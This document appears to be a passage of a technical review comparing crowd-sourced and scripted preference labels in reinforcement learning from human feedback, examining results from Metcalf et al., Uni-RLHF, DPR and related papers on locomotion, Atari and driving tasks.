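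The 58% match understates how well the crowd and the oracle agree on the pairs they both rank, because the oracle declared no ties in the first round and every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch. If the crowd called 30 of 100 pairs equal and picked the same winner as the oracle in 58 of the other 70, the overall match would be 58%, but the two teachers would agree on 83% of the pairs they both ranked. A tie also does much less damage than a reversed label.

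The remaining disagreements matter little if they concern clips of nearly equal value. A reward function can rank two clumsy movements in the wrong order and still give much more reward to a robot on its feet than to one on its back. Early in training, that difference is most of what the agent needs to learn. Tu and colleagues explained some of their language model's disagreements with a scripted teacher in a similar way.

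Running is a weak test of the claim, however, because the scores were taken so early that two teachers could easily look equal. A normalised return of about 1 means only that the agent has kept up with one trained on the true reward, and 20,000 steps after the first labels, the agent trained on the true reward had probably learned very little about running. With oracle labels, the score was 0.96 at this point but averaged 0.42 up to step 190,000, so the agent trained on the true reward must soon have pulled ahead.

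The full experiment gives less support to the idea that agreement is unimportant. Over all ten rounds, the crowd agreed with the oracle most often on walking and least often on standing, and the crowd-trained agents also ended furthest behind on standing. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three tasks and walking had a larger final gap than running despite its higher agreement.

### Training only on pairs that people agreed about

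Metcalf and colleagues tested whether leaving out the pairs people disagreed on would help, as it should if disagreement were a sign of bad labels. Using the first round's labels, they trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, on the 100 with the lowest, and on 100 drawn at random.

| Pairs used for training | Return, stand | Return, walk | Return, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawn at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
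| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The disputed pairs were the worst choice on every task. The agreed pairs were better than a random selection only on running, by less than a standard deviation, and were much worse than a random selection on walking. This may be because people agree most about obvious pairs, such as a robot on its feet beside one on the floor. A hundred such labels contain little information about finer differences, while a random selection includes close pairs as well as obvious ones.

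The test was weak. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the hundred with the highest agreement and the hundred with the lowest had 27 pairs in common. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so people still disagreed a good deal on most pairs in the "highest" group. The paper concludes in general that selecting labels by agreement does not meaningfully improve performance, but this conclusion rests on one early round and might not hold for later rounds, when people agreed more.

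### People agreed more as their agents fell behind

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement within a group, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement. Across the three tasks, it rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The crowd's labels were thus most useful compared with the oracle's when people disagreed most with one another.

Metcalf and colleagues interpret this in two incompatible ways. They list as a main finding that labelling becomes harder for people as the robot approaches the target behaviour, but when they discuss the votes, they suggest that it becomes easier, possibly because one of the two clips is more often a clearly better example.

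The match between the crowd and the oracle leaves the question open. It fell sharply in the second round for standing and running, and less for walking. In the last two rounds it fell again for walking, which fits the idea that people were struggling, but it rose slightly for the other two tasks. Standing fits that idea least, because people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs by the eighth round, yet it had the largest gap at the end.

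People can also agree with one another and still disagree with the true reward, and the instructions for the walking task could lead them to do so. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to prefer the robot that moves further to the right, and to consider height only if both robots move about equally far. The instructions set no limit on speed, but the true reward stops increasing at 1 m/s.

Suppose the robot in clip A moves at 2 m/s with its torso upright at a height of 1.1 metres, and the robot in clip B moves at 1 m/s with its torso upright at 1.2 metres. Both earn the full reward for speed. A's lower torso height reduces its reward to 0.95 per step, so over 50 steps the partial returns are about 48 for A and 50 for B. The oracle therefore prefers B, while anyone who follows the instructions prefers A because it travels twice as far.

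This conflict cannot arise until the robot moves faster than 1 m/s, so it would appear late in training, which is when the match on walking fell. It would hardly affect running, where the reward keeps rising up to 8 m/s, and the match on running did not fall. Ties may also have caused the drop on walking, since by the last round the crowd called walking clips equal about as often as it preferred one. Neither explanation accounts for the result on standing. Metcalf and colleagues did not test the effect of the instructions, but the example shows that a careful crowd could score lower because it followed them.

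### A walk that was a run

Metcalf and colleagues show a few frames of the behaviours the robot learned from the crowd. In the walking example, both feet are off the ground at once, so the robot is running. In the running example, it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground. They note that the two behaviours may technically be swapped.

Neither the instructions nor the benchmark rules this out. The instructions mention only distance and height, and Cao and colleagues point out that the true reward never penalises a robot for moving too fast. A robot that runs can therefore score full marks even when a person wanted it to walk.

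A different interpretation of the same task would have produced different scores. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5, a language model, the code for the walking task without its reward and asked for a reward function that would make the robot "walk normally". GPT-5's function gives the highest reward at exactly 1 m/s. A robot running at 2 m/s with perfect posture would get half of the available reward under that function, but all of it under the benchmark's.

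This study measures success by returns under the benchmark's reward, which also produced the oracle's labels. Metcalf and colleagues write that reward functions learned from people capture the target behaviour less well, but that target is the one in the benchmark's code. They could have asked some of the 2,033 people available to them to compare the finished robots. Without such a comparison, the oracle's lead of 0.91 to 0.80 on walking does not show that people would prefer its robot.

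### Does the study justify synthetic labels?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labels to develop methods and to run ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. They warn that conclusions about how well a method performs with synthetic labels may not hold with human ones, though they think these conclusions probably do hold until the last round of feedback.

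The returns after step 190,000 directly support the warning. That period makes up more than three fifths of the training run and includes the finished agent, which is what a user would get. Averaged over the whole run, the crowd's agents scored 0.60 on standing, compared with 0.82 for the oracle's.

The case for ablations is weaker, because the study contains none. Metcalf and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing only one method with human labels, but they also tested only one, PEBBLE with REED, an addition that Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had introduced in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Testing whether rankings carry over from scripted to human labels requires at least two methods and both kinds of label. RIME came first with one scripted teacher and last with another, which shows that a ranking can depend on the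 teacher.

With 50 oracle labels on the walking task, PEBBLE had a normalised return of 0.21 without REED and 0.66 with the version of REED used in the crowd study. With 500 oracle labels, the returns were 0.74 and 0.86. The crowd study shows how REED performs with human labels, but not whether it still beats plain PEBBLE by a similar margin.

Using REED may also have made the two teachers look more alike. REED trains part of the reward network to predict the robot's next state, using all the stored behaviour, labelled or not, so the network depends less on the labels to learn how the robot moves. A method without this training might be more affected by the difference between a crowd and an oracle.

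Some ablations are probably safe to run with a scripted teacher. For example, there is no obvious reason why the choice of teacher would reverse the result of changing how the agent explores before any labels arrive. The risk is greater for parts of a method that choose close pairs or use ties, because from the first round onwards the crowd and the oracle gave different kinds of answers to such pairs. Researchers cannot use an oracle that never reports ties to test whether a method learns well from them.

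## Uni-RLHF's crowd labels beside scripted labels

The Apple study used a single method, so it could not show whether methods rank the same under different teachers. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained six combinations of reward model and training algorithm on both human and scripted labels. Uni-RLHF is mainly a collection of human labels for 30 tasks, and it uses the scripted labels for comparison. Its release also includes the software that collected the human labels and a set of offline baselines, which are ready-made methods that learn from recordings.

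The software shows clips in a web browser and stores the answers. Workers can compare two clips, rate a single clip, mark its key moments or draw boxes around important objects. Nearly all the experiments use comparisons.

| Tasks | Datasets | Labelled pairs per dataset | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (Walker2d, Hopper, HalfCheetah) | 9 | 2,000 | 200 steps, 4 seconds |
| AntMaze | 6 | 2,000 | 200 steps, 4 seconds |
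| Robot hand (pen, door, hammer) | 6 | 2,000 | 50 steps, 3.3 seconds |
| Driving | 3 | 2,000 | 50 steps, 3.3 seconds |
| Atari games | 5 | 2,000 | 40 steps, 2 seconds |
| Walker, judged on five qualities such as speed and stride | 1 | 4,000 | 200 steps, 4 seconds |

### Instructions, examples and filters

The labels came from about 100 paid workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. For each task they received written rules and five worked examples in which the authors explained their own choices. They were also asked to play the Atari games for at least ten minutes.

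Yuan and colleagues then filtered the answers. They included pairs they had labelled themselves and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on those pairs. They also checked labels as they arrived and reworded the instructions to address common problems.

Uni-RLHF tested its labelling procedure on one driving task, a left turn at a junction. The researchers labelled 300 clips themselves and compared their answers with crowd labels collected under three conditions: the rules alone, the rules with worked examples, and the rules with both worked examples and filters. Agreement rose with each addition and reached 98% in the last condition.

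Uni-RLHF argues that human teachers suit practical problems better than scripted ones because unbiased expert feedback is scarce. The filtering weakens this argument. In the left-turn task, workers had to prefer a car that reached the finish to one that did not, and a car that stayed on the road without crashing to one that did not. If the clips tied on both, workers had to prefer the faster car, but they could call the clips equal if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 m/s. A programmer could turn these rules into a scripted teacher in a few lines. The 98% agreement shows that people can follow these rules, but not that they would have chosen them.

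If a worker would rather ride in the slower of two safe cars, their labels contradict the authors' and are discarded along with those of someone who clicks at random. The remaining labels are a realistic sample of what a company gets if it writes detailed guidelines and checks the work against them, but a less realistic sample of what people want from their own robot. The 98% also comes from a task with unusually precise rules. On Hopper, workers had to judge whether a robot had "an unstable center of gravity", which leaves more room for disagreement.

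### Which labels do better depends on the method

The recordings for the locomotion, maze and robot-hand tasks come from D4RL, a public collection for offline reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues trained a simple reward network and a transformer like the one in Preference Transformer, each on crowd labels and on scripted labels. They then trained policies with IQL, CQL and TD3BC, which trains a policy to choose actions that have high estimated value and stay close to the recorded ones. The table gives normalised scores averaged over three runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

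| Tasks | Algorithm | Simple network, scripted | Simple network, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Locomotion | CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| AntMaze | TD3BC | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
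| Robot hand | IQL | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand | TD3BC | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

With IQL, the scripted labels did slightly better in all six comparisons. With CQL and TD3BC, the crowd labels did better in all six comparisons that used the transformer, while the scripted labels did better in five of the six that used the simple network. Many of the gaps are tiny. The robot-hand averages include three datasets of expert recordings that are missing from the paper's list of labelled datasets, so it is unclear where their crowd labels came from.

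Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels are competitive with scripted ones in most environments and sometimes much better with CQL and TD3BC. However, the largest gap in the table is on locomotion with the simple network, where TD3BC scored 23 points lower with crowd labels than with scripted ones.

Bad labels alone cannot explain that gap. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the three Walker2d datasets, where IQL did slightly better with crowd labels than with scripted ones, using the same kind of reward network. Something in the learned rewards evidently hurts TD3BC's performance much more than IQL's.

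Part of the problem may be the scale of the learned rewards. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained on Uni-RLHF's crowd labels and found that the simple network gave very similar rewards to quite different states. The reward model averages three such networks. Normalising each network's rewards before averaging raised TD3BC's locomotion score from 51.9 to 64.1, but IQL's only from 73.3 to 74.2. For TD3BC, rescaling recovered about half of the 23 points without new labels. It might also have improved TD3BC's score with scripted labels, but Tu and colleagues did not test this.

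### Atari games

For the Atari games, Yuan and colleagues used a version of CQL and a reward network that takes images as input. The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs.

| Game | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 78.2 ± 7.8 |
| Breakout | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 79.9 ± 42.0 |
| Enduro | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 | 196.9 ± 4.9 |
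| Pong | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Qbert | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 | 11,013 ± 1,656 |

The paper reports that crowd labels consistently outperformed scripted ones. Crowd labels have a higher average in every game, but only the Breakout result is clear. The gap in Qbert is large, but the scripted runs also vary widely. In the other three games, the gaps are much smaller than the spreads.

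Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple reward function misses. But workers labeling Breakout, Enduro and Qbert were instructed to prefer the clip with more scoring, which is also how the scripted teacher chooses. A simpler explanation for Breakout is that many two-second clips probably contain no scoring. A person can still prefer the clip in which the paddle returns the ball, but a program that adds up points can only report a tie or pick arbitrarily. If it picked arbitrarily, many of its labels would have been noise, and a scripted teacher that reported ties might have done much better.

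Human labels did worse than synthetic ones in Ibarz and colleagues' Breakout experiment, but that agent learned by playing and could exploit the contractors' preference for hits. An agent that learns from fixed recordings has less opportunity to exploit such a preference.

### Driving and the short-sighted teacher

The driving experiments used IQL and measured how often the car completed its task.

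| Task | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a straight road | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Left turn | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Avoiding cars that cut in | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Three quarters of the crowd labels' advantage over scripted labels comes from the left turn, where the spreads are only 0.03. The comparison is also fairer than most because success is measured separately from the reward that produced the scripted labels.

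Yuan and colleagues propose a general explanation for results like this. Scripted labels contain no random mistakes, but they are "prone to shortsighted behaviors", while people judge flexibly and take a global view. The driving reward shows how this could happen. It adds one point for each unit of distance travelled, presumably a metre, and subtracts 40 for a collision. Small rewards for being in the right lane cancel a small penalty for each time step.

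Suppose one five-second clip shows a car waiting in the correct lane behind a stopped vehicle, and another shows a car driving in the correct lane at 10 m/s and hitting the vehicle ahead at the end. The partial returns are 0 and 50 − 40 = 10, so an oracle teacher prefers the crash, while a worker who follows the instructions prefers the car that waited. The crash also ends the second car's journey early, a loss that a regret teacher would count but the sum within the clip leaves out.

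The example supports this explanation better than the results do. The car trained directly on the true reward succeeded in only 53% of left turns, about the same as with scripted labels. It never learned from short clips, so short-sighted labels cannot explain its failures. In one failure the paper illustrates, it did not slow down in time and hit the vehicle ahead, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped and waited. The true reward is hand-written and may be a poor guide to finishing the turn, and the crowd workers had better instructions.

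Short-sighted labels should have hurt IQL on the D4RL tasks too, but scripted labels did slightly better than the crowd's there. Yuan and colleagues could have tested their explanation by labelling the same pairs by regret, or by turning the workers' rules into a program. If the program had matched the crowd's success rate, the crowd's advantage would have come from the rules and not from human judgement. The paper does not report how often the crowd and the scripted teacher agreed on the same pairs.

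### Three runs and a second attempt

Three runs are very few when results vary this much. TD3BC with the simple network and crowd labels averaged 74.5 on one Walker2d dataset, with a standard deviation of 59.1, and 48.0 on one Hopper dataset, with a standard deviation of 40.5. Crowd labels' eight-point lead under TD3BC with the transformer comes almost entirely from two of the nine locomotion datasets.

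In *DPR*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments with Uni-RLHF's code and both the crowd and scripted labels, using five runs. They also added their own two reward models, DPR and C-DPR. The table gives average locomotion scores, recalculated from the individual dataset scores because several printed averages do not match those scores.

| Reward model | IQL, scripted | IQL, crowd | TD3BC, scripted | TD3BC, crowd |
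|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 73.3 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 45.9 |
| Transformer | 61.9 | 75.7 | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| DPR | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| C-DPR | 74.3 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 81.2 |

The results for the simple network held up, including TD3BC's large drop with crowd labels, but the two papers disagree under all three algorithms about whether crowd or scripted labels are better for a transformer. With TD3BC, crowd labels went from 8 points ahead of scripted labels to 10 behind. With IQL, they went from 1 point behind to 14 ahead. With CQL, which the table leaves out, they went from 4 points ahead to 3 behind.

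Some individual scores changed greatly. On the Hopper recordings of a partly trained agent, the transformer with TD3BC and crowd labels scored 99.4 (standard deviation 0.9) in the first paper and 22.4 (standard deviation 11.0) in the second. The variation between runs that these standard deviations measure is too small to explain the drop. All the runs in each paper may have shared a single trained reward model, in which case the standard deviations showed only how much policy training varied.

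The way the transformer assigns rewards may also matter, because it learns from 200-step clips but has to assign rewards to episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Tu and colleagues found that its rewards for a Hopper robot rose and fell in a 200-step cycle and barely reflected the jumps and landings, while the simple network's rewards tracked them well. This casts doubt on Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that the transformer suits human labels because it captures key events.

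*Uni-RLHF* also appears to contain copying errors. The published version gives identical true-reward scores for IQL and TD3BC on all three Walker2d datasets (80.91, 82.15 and 111.72), down to the standard deviations. With these entries, TD3BC's locomotion average would be 76.05, but the paper prints 76.45. Pang and colleagues give different TD3BC entries (82.71, 85.62 and 110.03), which produce the printed average. The average is therefore probably right, and the errors do not affect the comparison between scripted and crowd labels.

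Two other repetitions are more worrying. On one Hopper dataset, IQL with the transformer and scripted labels has exactly the same score, 64.42 ± 21.52, as TD3BC with the true reward. In an experiment on choosing pairs, which should have used only 100 crowd labels, two of the three maze scores match results from the main experiments, which used 2,000 labels.

### Do methods keep their order?

Of the two older reward models, the simple network does better than the transformer under TD3BC with scripted labels but worse with crowd labels. This happened in both papers, even though most of the transformer's other results did not repeat. A researcher who compared the two models using only scripted labels would choose the one that does worse with crowd labels.

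DPR's advantage over both older models is more stable. It uses a diffusion network, which learns to remove noise added to data, to recognise steps that resemble those in preferred clips, and it gives those steps a higher reward. On locomotion, it scored higher than both models with either kind of label under all three algorithms, though the size of its advantage still depended on the teacher. Under TD3BC, it beat the simple network by 34 points with crowd labels and by 6 with scripted ones.

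C-DPR's network also takes as input whether a step came from the preferred or the rejected clip. With crowd labels, C-DPR scored slightly higher than DPR under both IQL and TD3BC, but with scripted labels it scored about 5 points lower. Its leads with crowd labels are too small to show that it is better, and a few datasets account for most of its losses with scripted labels. Even so, Pang and colleagues based their conclusion that C-DPR outperforms DPR on crowd labels, and the results with scripted labels would have suggested the opposite.

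Similar scores on these recordings are weak evidence that two sets of labels are equally good. *CLARIFY* avoids D4RL for this reason, citing findings that agents can score well there even with wrong rewards. In Pang and colleagues' results, DPR and IQL averaged 65 on locomotion with only two labelled pairs per dataset, compared with 79 for all 2,000 pairs. On one Walker2d dataset, every version of IQL in *Uni-RLHF* scored between 109 and 112, whatever the labels or reward model.

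The learned rewards look much worse when the agent can try behaviour that isn't in the recordings. Pang and colleagues also used them to train agents by trial and error with PPO. Agents trained on the simple network's rewards got lower returns than agents trained on the true reward in all nine cases, and negative returns in four. The same faults in the rewards may have done little damage offline because offline algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour.

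### Later papers that train on the crowd's labels

Most later work uses Uni-RLHF's human labels without a scripted comparison. Tu and colleagues reported that their method averaged 82.9 on locomotion, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. They copied several of the competing scores from other papers, including most of those for DPPO, which had learned from human labels collected by Kim and colleagues and by DPPO's own team. The ranking therefore reflects differences between labellers as well as methods.

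*PrefMoE* (2026) trains on crowdsourced labels for six locomotion and two AntMaze datasets. The labels are very probably Uni-RLHF's. The methods it compares against include an offline version of RIME, which discards or reverses suspect labels. Uni-RLHF's workers had already passed an accuracy filter, so the comparison may understate how much RIME's filtering would help with unfiltered crowd labels.
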